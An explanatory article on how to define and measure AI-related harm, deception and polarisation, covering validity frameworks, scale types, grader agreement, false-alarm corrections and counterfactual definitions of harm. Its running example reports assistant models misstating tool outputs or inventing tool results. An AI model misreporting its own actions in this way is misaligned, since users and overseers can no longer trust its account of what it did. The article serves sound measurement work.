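# How to define, measure and attribute AI-related harm, polarisation and deception

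## What it takes to turn a disputed concept into a score

Measuring AI-related harm means putting numbers on the bad things that AI systems do or help cause, such as false statements, deceived users, unjust decisions and growing public hostility towards political opponents. Developers need these numbers to decide whether a model is fit for release, and regulators and courts need them to decide who should be held responsible for damage. But harm, deception, misinformation and polarisation have no agreed definitions, so anyone who wants to measure them must first decide what to count.

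Nobody can score the claim that "the assistant deceives people." Some readers think deception requires an intention to mislead, while others would count any false answer. The claim also doesn't specify which people, how often, or compared with what. A narrower measure is the number of assistant turns, per 100,000 in a given month, in which the assistant falsely tells the user that it used a tool, as labelled by a named grader. A turn is one reply, a tool is a program the assistant can call, such as a web search, and a grader is a person or AI model that labels outputs according to a fixed instruction. Two people who disagree about the nature of deception can both calculate this number and should get roughly the same result.

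OpenAI has published a measure very close to this. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tracks a category called "Lying About Tools", which covers replies that misstate a tool's output or invent a result. In the ChatGPT conversations sampled, GPT-5.4 produced 206.8 such replies per 100,000 turns, and the earlier GPT-5.2 produced 65.0. These counts stand even if one considers inventing a search result sloppiness rather than lying, because that objection concerns the category's name.

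### From the word to the number

Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, set out four levels for turning a concept into a score, writing for political scientists who were then arguing over how to score countries for democracy. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapted the scheme to AI. The top level is the background concept, the full range of meanings people attach to a word. The next is the systematised concept, the explicit definition a researcher chooses from that range and ties to things one can observe. Measurement instruments are the procedures that produce numbers, such as annotation guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules. The measurements are the numbers themselves.

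Wallach and colleagues use the example of measuring text that demeans social groups in the outputs of a system built on a language model. The background concept covers every social group and every idea of what it means to demean one. To systematise it, the researchers might choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and define demeaning text as text that carries dehumanising or offensive associations or threatens people's security or dignity. Two annotators could still interpret that definition quite differently, so the researchers narrow it further, to linguistic patterns that annotators can identify in the text. They take these patterns from earlier research: equating a group with an animal, urging others to treat it like one, and equating it with an object or a disease. Each pattern becomes an indicator, an observable variable that stands for part of the concept, and its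 value here is the number of times the pattern occurs in one output.

Systematisation ends with a rule for combining the indicators, which in this example is addition. An output that compares older workers to cattle once and to worn-out machinery twice scores 3. Choosing addition involves judgements, even though it looks neutral. Three mild comparisons score higher than one vicious one, and a total of 40 over a thousand outputs could come from forty outputs with one comparison each or from a single output containing forty.

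Operationalisation turns the definition into an instrument, which requires choosing annotators. Sociolinguists know the patterns, members of the groups have experience that outsiders lack, and crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) cost least but may need more training. The annotators then need guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a pilot round to reveal ambiguities. The next process, application, means using the instrument on actual outputs.

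In the last process, interrogation, researchers use validity tests from social science to check whether the numbers reflect the concept. Wallach and colleagues imagine disabled reviewers pointing out that the list of patterns omits a familiar one, calling disabled people "inspirational", which a search for hostile words would miss. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) includes this kind of praise in its more detailed list of demeaning patterns because it reduces people to one flattering trait. The missing pattern is a fault in the definition, whereas a programming bug that drops one indicator from the sum, another of Wallach and colleagues' examples, is a fault in the instrument that debating the meaning of "demeaning" would not fix. Adcock and Collier wanted the two kinds of dispute kept separate for this reason. They also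 warned researchers against claiming that the background concept rules out every definition except their own.

Makers of AI benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, often build a test without first working out what the concept covers. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping, relied on crowdworkers and gave only a high-level definition of a stereotype. As Wallach and colleagues observe, the workers had to use their own ideas, for instance on whether a true generalisation about a group counts. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they measured, and 47.8% of those definitions concerned a contested concept. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measures what its makers intended. *The Benchmark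 Trap* (2026) cites the review in concluding that many benchmarks are largely useless. The review can't support so strong a conclusion, since a team may build a sound test and leave out the evidence, but readers of such a paper can't tell whether the test is sound.

### What a scorable measure has to state

Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, describe a measurement task with a four-slot template, "the *amount* of a *concept* in *instances* from a *population*". Filling in the slots defines most of the measurement. So that others can repeat or challenge the score, its makers should state eight things, each of which the OpenAI measure illustrates.

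| To state | Question it settles | "Lying About Tools", from Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What counts? | A reply that misstates a tool's output or invents a tool-backed result |
| Unit | One what? | One assistant turn, the last in the sampled conversation |
| Population | Out of all what? | ChatGPT traffic on "Thinking" models from users who let OpenAI use their data; no business, employee, programming-interface or Temporary Chat traffic, and no file attachments |
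| Sampling | How does a case get in? | A uniform sample of eligible traffic, about 700,000 conversations for GPT-5.4 |
| Instrument | Who or what labels it? | The model GPT-5 Thinking, with a fixed prompt |
| Comparison | High or low against what? | GPT-5.2, at 65.0 per 100,000 |
| Time window | When? | 12 to 26 March 2026 for GPT-5.4; 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 for GPT-5.2 |
| Rule for unclear cases | Which way do doubtful ones go? | The grader's prompt decides; the one-line definition leaves open whether, say, rounding a tool's figure misstates it |

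Leaving out any of these can change the number a great deal. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a team that wants to know how often a search assistant stereotypes people in ordinary use. If the team samples from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad outputs, it will vastly overestimate the rate. The same sample would suit a team collecting material to build a filter, so the right population depends on the purpose.

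The time window matters because users change as well as models. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, though OpenAI's adjustments during a deployment may account for part of that. Wallach and colleagues illustrate unclear cases with the question of whether a model has regurgitated a piece of its training data. The minimum length of a piece could reasonably be set at 30 tokens (words or fragments of words) or at 50. Unless a minimum is set, two careful graders will report different rates for the same model, and the outcome of a copyright dispute can depend on the difference.

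### What the numbers allow

A score of 4 may be a label, a rank or a quantity, and this determines which arithmetic is valid. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, distinguished four types of scale. On a nominal scale the numbers are only labels, such as 1 for a privacy breach and 2 for an injury, so one can count cases and identify the most common type. An ordinal scale adds order, as in severity grades from minor to critical, which allows medians and percentiles. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, and it allows averages. A ratio scale, such as a count or a sum of money, also has a true zero, so it is meaningful to report that GPT-5.4 misreported its tool use about three times as often as GPT-5.2.

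*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) presents Stevens's argument as a principle of using only statistics that hold up when one legitimate set of numbers replaces another. Averages of severity grades fail this test. Suppose graders mark incidents 1 for annoyance, 2 for lost money, 3 for injury and 4 for death. System A causes four incidents, all of grade 2. System B causes three of grade 1 and one of grade 4. The averages are 2.0 and 1.75, so A looks worse, although B caused a death. The grades convey only order, so the labels 1, 2, 3 and 10 would work equally well, but they raise B's average to 3.25 and make B look worse. The median ranks the two systems the same way under both sets of labels, but it puts B at grade 1 and so does not reflect the death. Reporting the share of incidents at each grade avoids both problems.

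Stevens himself did not want to ban such averages, which he granted often lead to fruitful results, but he held that they mislead to the extent that the steps are unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, reject his typology as a guide to analysis and complain that its users ignore both the early criticisms and decades of later work in data analysis. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, find the dispute still open for questionnaires that sum many related items. There is much more agreement that the grades of a single item should not be treated as evenly spaced, and a severity grade is usually a single item. Syiem and Velloso also cite work showing that assuming even spacing can produce false findings, miss real ones and reverse the order of two groups.

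Statistical models exist that estimate the steps from the data. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), which criticises AI leaderboards for averaging ordinal scores, recommends the many-facet Rasch model. In that model the odds of receiving grade k rather than the grade just below it depend on four quantities:

log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here θ is the system's underlying tendency to score high, δ the difficulty of the test item, α the severity of the rater, and τₖ the height of the step up to grade k. The steps can differ in size and are sometimes out of order. *Rating the Raters* (2026) fitted a model of this family to ratings by AI models and found a step out of order in some items, including "Insult", although the raters agreed closely on most items. Scores also depend on the layout of the scale. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), a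 study of language models scoring texts, about one text in five changed category when the researchers altered the number of points on the scale, whether it included negative values, or whether it used whole grades or a continuous range.

### Outputs, people and societies

Whether a statement is false, whether a person is misled and whether a society is divided are separate questions, and measuring one gives no evidence about the next until somebody establishes a causal link. A false answer misleads nobody if the user recognises it as false, and an answer made up of true sentences can mislead by what it leaves out. A million people who all come to believe the same falsehood may be less divided than before. So the 206.8 replies per 100,000 are not a count of deceived users. To get that count, a researcher would have to find out how many users believed the reply and how many of those would have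 been right without it.

Corvi and colleagues separate text from its effects using speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language that distinguishes what a speaker does in saying something from what happens as a result. An earlier list of harms had treated both stereotyping and "lack of public participation", meaning that people become less able to take part in public debate, as features of text. Corvi and colleagues reply that studying outputs alone cannot measure lack of participation, and that measuring it probably requires observing people over time under different experimental conditions. Their own scheme is less strict about stereotyping, because they hold that a stereotyping output entrenches a harmful social hierarchy as soon as the system produces it, before anyone has reacted. This makes one social effect true by definition, so a researcher who wants to know whether attitudes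 changed still has to study people.

In statistical notation, the effect of an AI system on a person is Y1 − Y0. Y is the outcome of interest, say 1 if the person holds a certain false belief at the end of the week and 0 if not. Y1 is the value Y would take with the system, and Y0 is the value it would take without the system, for the same person in the same week.

| Y1 | Y0 | Effect of the system on this person |
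|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None: the person would have held the false belief anyway |
| 1 | 0 | It misled the person |
| 0 | 1 | It protected the person from the false belief |
| 0 | 0 | None |

We can observe only one of the two values for each person. If someone used the assistant and now believes something false, Y1 is 1, but Y0 is unknown, so the person could belong in either of the first two rows.

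Software lets researchers come closer to seeing how two models would respond to the same conversation. Williams and colleagues took conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, kept everything up to a user's message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. In these reruns, GPT-5.4 lied about tools at a rate of 198.2 per 100,000, compared with 65.0 for GPT-5.2 in actual use. This suggests that the rise came mostly from the model rather than from changes in what users asked. However, the reruns are imperfect copies of real use. For another category, they gave a rate of 1.7, while the true rate was 35.2.

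The same person can't be observed both with and without the assistant, so researchers compare groups. Suppose they randomly assign 1,000 people to use the assistant and 1,000 to do without it, and 300 of the first group end up with the false belief, against 240 of the second. Because assignment was random, the difference of 60 per thousand estimates the average of Y1 − Y0. This is a net figure, so it would be the same whether the assistant misled 60 people per thousand and protected none, or misled 160 and protected 100. A measure that counts only losses therefore can't be calculated from this difference alone.

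Y0, the outcome without the system, needs to be described as exactly as Y1. Without the system, the person might have asked a friend, used a search engine or never looked the matter up, and the same assistant can appear harmful compared with one of these alternatives and helpful compared with another.

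## Checking that a measure is reliable and valid

A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if the result reflects the concept it is meant to measure. A grader that labels every reply "harmful" is perfectly reliable but not valid. Reliability is easier to test, so researchers usually start by having two or more graders independently label the same outputs.

### Agreement between graders

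The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of outputs that both graders label the same way. It is misleading when the property is rare. If two graders each flag a random 1% of replies as deceptive, they will still agree on about 98% of replies, because both leave nearly everything unflagged.

Krippendorff's alpha, a common statistic for content analysis, corrects for chance:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

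Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled and reassigned at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance. It works for any number of graders, even if some of them did not label every output. The table shows two invented sets of 1,000 replies with the same raw agreement.

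| | Rare property | Common property |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders flag the reply | 2 | 492 |
| Only grader A flags it | 8 | 8 |
| Only grader B flags it | 8 | 8 |
| Neither flags it | 982 | 492 |
| Raw agreement | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Observed disagreement, Dₒ | 0.0160 | 0.0160 |
| Expected disagreement, Dₑ | 0.0198 | 0.5003 |
| Alpha | 0.19 | 0.97 |

In the case where flags are rare, the graders gave 2,000 labels, of which 20 were flags. Two labels drawn at random differ with probability 2 × (20/2,000) × (1,980/1,999), or 0.0198, so the graders disagreed almost as often as they would have by chance.

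Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for two graders, is also 0.19 here. Medical statisticians call high agreement with low kappa the kappa paradox, and some consider it a defect in kappa. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends a different statistic, Gwet's AC1, when one outcome accounts for more than about 60% of cases. The choice of statistic can change how reliable the ratings appear. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, which are "moderate" and "substantial" on a popular scale. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that this scale is inappropriate for AC1.

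For the rare property in the table, AC1 is high, at 0.98, because of the 982 replies that neither grader flagged. But anyone measuring a rare harm wants to know whether graders pick out the same harmful replies, and these two agreed on only 2 of the 18 that at least one of them flagged. The low alpha is the better guide here, and publishing the four counts lets readers judge for themselves.

Experts disagree too. In their review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues had a second reviewer read 46 of the papers, and the average chance-corrected agreement was 0.524, so their percentages depend somewhat on who read which paper. With an AI grader, one can also check whether repeated ratings of the same response match. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) did this with 12 AI graders, using responses to 5,000 prompts. The ratings varied with the random seed enough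 to undermine their reliability, and they clustered near the top of the scale.

### Seven kinds of evidence about validity

Wallach and colleagues list seven "lenses" for examining validity, each a different source of evidence. One is face validity, which is whether the measure looks reasonable to people who inspect it. If someone reads fifty replies flagged as deceptive and finds that thirty are fiction the user asked for, the measure is wrongly counting fiction as deception. Such impressions are subjective, so they need support from other evidence.

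A measure has content validity if its definition includes the important parts of the concept and nothing else, and the instrument follows that definition. A deception measure that counts only false statements omits misleading selections of true ones. A polarisation index that covers only opinions on tax and immigration omits how much the two sides dislike each other. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of about 210 safety benchmarks, found that 68% rely on single-turn exchanges, which can't capture harm that builds up over a conversation. Only 38% explicitly base their definitions or proxies on an established framework, regulation or social standard.

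A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same concept, and discriminant validity if it does not agree closely with measures of different concepts. If two deception tests rank the same models in opposite orders, at least one of them is measuring something else, or they define deception differently. If a deception test ranks models in the same order as a mathematics test, it may be measuring general ability. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske combined the two ideas into one check. Scores for the same concept from different methods should agree more closely than scores for different concepts from the same method.

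Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, applied this check to five harm benchmarks, all of which take their categories from AI providers' usage policies. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer (a grader with its instructions and scale). The researchers ran 13 open models on all five sets of prompts and had every scorer label the same responses. On the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's prompts, the strictest scorer, which requires specific harmful details, labelled about 12% of responses unsafe, while the benchmark's own scorer, which counts almost any answer as unsafe, labelled around 97% unsafe. Changing the scorer generally moved the results more than changing the prompts, though only for 8 of the 13 models.

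The next table gives some of their results by type of harm. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

| Type of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
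| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Four of the ten categories, including fraud, passed narrowly. A benchmark's ranking of models on fraud is almost as similar to its own rankings on other harms as it is to another benchmark's ranking on fraud. Even the fraud scores may therefore reflect a general willingness to comply with harmful requests. With only 13 models, such small margins are weak evidence, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the analysis exploratory. The categories that failed did so by much wider margins. On privacy, for example, scorers disagreed about whether it is harmful to explain how data breaches expose personal information.

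Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in a larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero with other tests under the same label. How similarly two benchmarks ranked the models was predicted better by whether both used an AI grader than by whether they shared a concept.

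BBQ, a widely used bias test, shows how a test can measure something other than what it was meant to measure. One question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that one can't tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with results on reasoning tests than with results on other bias tests. Yet companies often report BBQ as the only bias result for a new model.

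Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate what benchmarks measure from the effect of model size. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks using factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. A standard analysis produced one factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and this factor correlated with model size. Apparent general ability may therefore largely reflect model size.

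In Kearns's alternative, model size influences the hidden abilities, and scores rise along an S-shaped curve. This gave three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns credits including size with removing the dominant factor, but using the S-shaped curve without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). Kearns's method also predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis with a lower average error than a rival method (1.156 against 1.473), but the difference was not statistically significant. None of the tasks concerned safety, but anyone comparing deception scores between a small model and a large one should check whether the difference simply reflects size.

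Predictive validity is whether scores predict something outside the test. If models with high deception scores in the laboratory mislead users no more often in practice than models with low scores, the test is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model. Hypothesis validity is whether scores match what researchers already know. A deception measure fails this check if it gives a model the same score when the model is told to mislead as when it is told to be honest. So does a polarisation index that places party activists no further apart than people who ignore politics.

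Consequential validity covers the effects of using the measure. Wallach and colleagues describe a score for demeaning text that developers use to suppress such text. This could block replies to members of the demeaned groups who want help writing about their own lives. Using a harm score this way could also block replies to victims of abuse, and developers may learn to game any score that matters to them. Samuel Messick, who proposed consequential validity in 1987, considered consequences fundamental to validity, though one might call these effects reasons against using a measure rather than evidence that its numbers are wrong.

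### When the property is rare

Even a grader that seems very accurate can produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour it looks for is rare. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean cases that it leaves alone. If a model deceives in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9% catches 9 of the 10. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 99,990 clean replies, which is about 100. It therefore reports about 109 deceptive replies per 100,000, nearly eleven times the true rate, and only about 8% of the replies it flags are real cases.

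If one knows the two error rates, one can work backwards. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation for AI graders. The observed rate is the sum of the real cases caught and the clean cases wrongly flagged:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

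true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.00009 / 0.899, which recovers the true rate of 10 per 100,000.

The corrected rate is accurate only if the researcher knows the specificity almost exactly. If the true specificity is 99.90% but the researcher uses 99.91%, the corrected rate comes out at 21 per 100,000. Using 99.89% gives about −1, which is impossible. An error of 0.01 percentage points thus shifts the estimate by about as much as the true rate itself. Errors in sensitivity matter far less here, since using 80% instead of 90% gives a corrected rate of about 11.

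People would have to label about 380,000 clean replies to estimate the specificity to within 0.01 percentage points with 95% confidence. A random sample of that size would contain about 38 real cases, so the researchers could count those and do without the grader. Having people reread only the flagged replies, about 109 in every 100,000, is much less work. That removes the false alarms and leaves only the missed cases to estimate.

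Williams and colleagues' figures for lying about tools allow a rough check of their grader's specificity. The grader flagged 65.0 replies per 100,000 from GPT-5.2, so even if every flag was a mistake, its specificity on those replies was about 99.93%. This alone doesn't show how many of the 65 flags were correct, or whether the grader was equally accurate on replies from GPT-5.4.

### Correcting an AI grader with human labels

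The correction is more practical for common properties. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considers a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. Its raw scores overstate a model's accuracy if the true figure is below 75% and understate it if the true figure is higher. A model that got every answer wrong would still score 30%, because the grader accepts 30% of incorrect answers.

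To correct the score, researchers estimate the grader's two error rates from a small calibration sample that both people and the grader have labelled. The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in those error rates as well as in the test results. For a raw score of 30%, about 200 human labels are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide, provided the grader labels a very large test set. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

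Lee and colleagues tried the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. They used GPT-4.1-mini to grade six models. They calibrated on 10% of the human votes, tested on the rest, and repeated this over 100 random splits. The correction reduced the bias for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits. But the intervals were on average 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

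A team that pays for human labels could also skip the AI grader and estimate the rate directly from the labels. On Chatbot Arena, this would have been more precise than using any of the seven AI graders that Lee and colleagues compared, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to be worth using on an easier benchmark. Their formula implies that a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both to be more precise than direct labelling, even when half of all cases have the property. At a true rate of 10 per 100,000, the grader would need about 99.99% on both.

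The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates in the calibration sample as in the test data. If it does, the share of correct answers can differ between the two without biasing the result, which is an advantage over several rival methods. A team might therefore label one model's outputs and reuse the grader's error rates for other models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can give badly wrong results.

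Fiedler compared two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With the raw labels from one AI grader, Mistral Large, Gemma appeared 12.7 points less accurate, and the correction with shared error rates increased that gap to 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). The grader's Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, barely better than chance. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any error in the rest of the formula.

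Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from human labels for each model and uses the grader's labels only to refine the estimate. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models. The same problem could affect a comparison of deception rates, because a grader that is better at recognising one model's lies will make that model look more deceptive than another that lies just as often.

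### Contested concepts have no true score

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth, but a contested concept may have no truth for the labels to match. If people disagree in principle about whether an assistant's white lie counts as deception, a grader's "sensitivity to deception" has no single value. Wallach and colleagues accept that abstract concepts have no observable, universally agreed labels. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark called HarmBench, starts from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom's demanding condition that a test can measure an attribute only if that attribute exists. A tendency to refuse harmful requests might meet this condition. "AI harm" in general probably doesn't, since privacy breaches and physical injuries need not share an underlying cause.

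Evaluators often merge several people's ratings of an output into one "gold" label, which hides their disagreement, and then choose the AI grader that best matches these labels. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that existing validation methods can select a grader that performs up to 34% worse than the one selected by methods that allow for disagreement.

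A partial reply is that labels can be right or wrong relative to an explicit definition, the systematised concept, even while people dispute the broader idea. Evidence can also rule out a measure even when nobody knows the right score. A scorer that labels 97% of responses unsafe can hardly distinguish between models, however harm is defined. Under any reasonable definition of bias, a bias test shouldn't lower a model's score for poor reasoning.

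Low agreement between measures doesn't always mean that one of them is wrong. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that need not correlate. An index of AI harms might reasonably work in the same way. Validity tests also can't show which of two defensible definitions to use. For example, one privacy benchmark may count any explanation of how data breaches work, while another may count only step-by-step help with committing one. Both can be reliable and valid for their own definitions, so the choice depends on whether the user is worried about the spread of such knowledge or about direct assistance to criminals.

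## Measuring harm from an AI system's decision

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives an example in which an AI system misses an operable tumour on a brain scan and the patient dies. The family and the hospital agree that the patient would probably have lived if a human had read the scan. They can still disagree about whether the system harmed the patient, because the hospital wants to compare the death only with outcomes that were possible under its policy of using the system. Once they agree on which outcome to compare the death with, they can measure the harm as the loss relative to that outcome.

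Philosophers call this idea the counterfactual comparative account. It holds that an action harms a person if and only if the person would have been better off, on balance, without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the account into a formula:

harm = expected value of max(0, U(default action) − U(actual action))

U is utility, a number for how well off the person ends up. The default action, such as giving no treatment, is the baseline. The "max" replaces negative values with zero, so a person who gains from the action counts as unharmed, and their gain does not cancel out someone else's loss. The formula uses an expected value because nobody observes what would have happened under the default action.

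Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Since any change in a person's utility is a gain, a loss or zero, Richens and colleagues can prove that

expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default = expected benefit − expected harm

The left side is the average effect, the net figure that a randomised trial measures.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

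Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom then die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive. If survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, and the default is no treatment, 100 patients divide as follows.

| What happens to the patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
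|---|---|---|
| Lives, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 30 | 40 |
| Dies, but would have lived untreated (harm) | 0 | 10 |
| Lives either way | 50 | 40 |
| Dies either way | 20 | 10 |

Both treatments save a net 30 patients per 100, but the counterfactual harm is 0% for treatment 1 and 10% for treatment 2. The formula also applies to a single patient once the outcome is known. If a patient dies after treatment 2, there is a 50% chance that the patient would have lived untreated, so the expected harm is 0.5. The expected harm is 0 for a patient who dies after treatment 1.

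An AI system that maximises only survival would rate the two treatments equally, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. They propose that the system instead maximise expected utility minus λ times expected harm, where λ is its "harm aversion". With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. Using a model of drug doses fitted to trial data, they found doses that were as effective as those chosen by the standard method but caused significantly less harm.

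The figure of 10% depends on the assumption that the patients killed by treatment 2 were as likely as anyone else to recover untreated. The treatment's harm would be 0% if it killed only patients who would have died anyway, and 20% if it killed only patients who would have lived.

### A rival definition

For the same two treatments, the definition that Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) propose in *Quantifying Harm* gives 16% and 20%. They count harm only if the action caused the outcome and the outcome is worse than a default utility, which is a level of wellbeing rather than an action. The amount of harm, relative to one alternative action, is

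harm = max(0, min(default utility, utility under the alternative) − actual utility)

If several alternatives qualify, the one that gives the largest harm counts. The paper's example is a diner whose meal costs $100 in a restaurant where a 20% tip is customary. A diner who has $30 in cash and tips $20 does not harm the waiter, although a $30 tip was possible, because $20 meets the default. A diner who has only $5 and tips $1 harms the waiter by the value of $4, because the best available alternative was a $5 tip.

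Beckers and colleagues also use a broader test of causation. Under the ordinary "but-for" test, an action causes an outcome only if the outcome would have been different without the action. Suppose a military drone bombs a refugee camp just before rebels were going to attack it and kill everyone there. The refugees would have died anyway, so the bombing fails the but-for test, yet most people would say it killed them. The broader test, called actual causation, lets us hold some facts fixed as they really were. The rebels never attacked, and if we hold that fixed, the refugees would have lived without the bombing.

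Two changes turn Richens's figures into those of Beckers and colleagues. One is to compare each treatment with every alternative, including the other treatment. After treatment 1, 20% of patients die, and treatment 2 would have cured 80% of them, which gives 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. Treatment 2 also comes out at 16% at this stage, because 80% of the patients it kills would have survived under treatment 1. (These calculations assume that a patient's responses to the two treatments and to the disease are independent.)

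The test of causation also changes. The remaining 4% of patients whom treatment 2 kills would have died of the disease under either alternative, but like the drone, the treatment kills them first, so they count towards treatment 2's total under actual causation. Nobody is added to treatment 1's total, because treatment 1 fails to stop the disease but never kills anyone.

| Rule for counting a death as harm | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
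|---|---|---|
| The patient would have lived untreated (Richens and colleagues) | 0% | 10% |
| The patient would have lived under at least one alternative | 16% | 16% |
| As above, plus deaths where the treatment killed before the disease could (Beckers and colleagues) | 16% | 20% |

The default utility in the last row is that of a cured patient, so every death the treatment caused counts in full.

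Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so leaving patients untreated would be preferable to treatment 2. This follows only if the doctor cares about little besides avoiding harm. Under Richens's rule, no treatment scores 0.5 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so no treatment scores higher only if λ is above 3. Under Beckers and colleagues' own definition, inventing a third treatment that cured everyone would raise the harm from treatment 1 from 16% to 20%, even though treatment 1 would affect the same patients exactly as before. Richens's measure is better suited to finding out how a system affected people compared with not having it. The measure of Beckers and colleagues also includes the loss from passing over a better option, so anyone reporting it needs to list the options considered.

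### What a randomised trial can show

Let p1 be the share of people who do well with the treatment and p0 the share who do well without it. A randomised trial measures both. Everyone the treatment harms would have done well without it, so harm can't exceed p0. They also do badly with it, so harm can't exceed 1 − p1. In the other direction, harm equals benefit minus the average effect, p1 − p0, and since benefit can't be negative, harm is at least p0 − p1. Together:

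max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ harm ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1)

For both treatments in the example, p0 is 0.5 and p1 is 0.8, so harm lies between 0% and 20%. A larger trial would not narrow this range, because the trial produces the same data whether the true harm is 0% or 10%.

Additional information can narrow the range of possible harm. Suppose a gene divides the patients in half. Among carriers, 90% survive untreated and 60% survive with treatment, so treatment harms between 30% and 40% of them. Among the rest, 10% survive untreated and everyone survives with treatment, so none are harmed. The overall survival rates are still 50% and 80%, but the share of all patients harmed is now between 15% and 20%.

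Assumptions can also narrow the range, though they may be wrong. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) shows that the range obtained without assumptions is the same whether outcomes are fully determined by hidden traits or partly random. If no hidden traits matter and all remaining variation is chance, the paper's approach gives a single figure for harm, p0 × (1 − p1), which is 10% in the example. That figure is correct for treatment 2 but wrong for treatment 1, and the trial data could not reveal the mistake.

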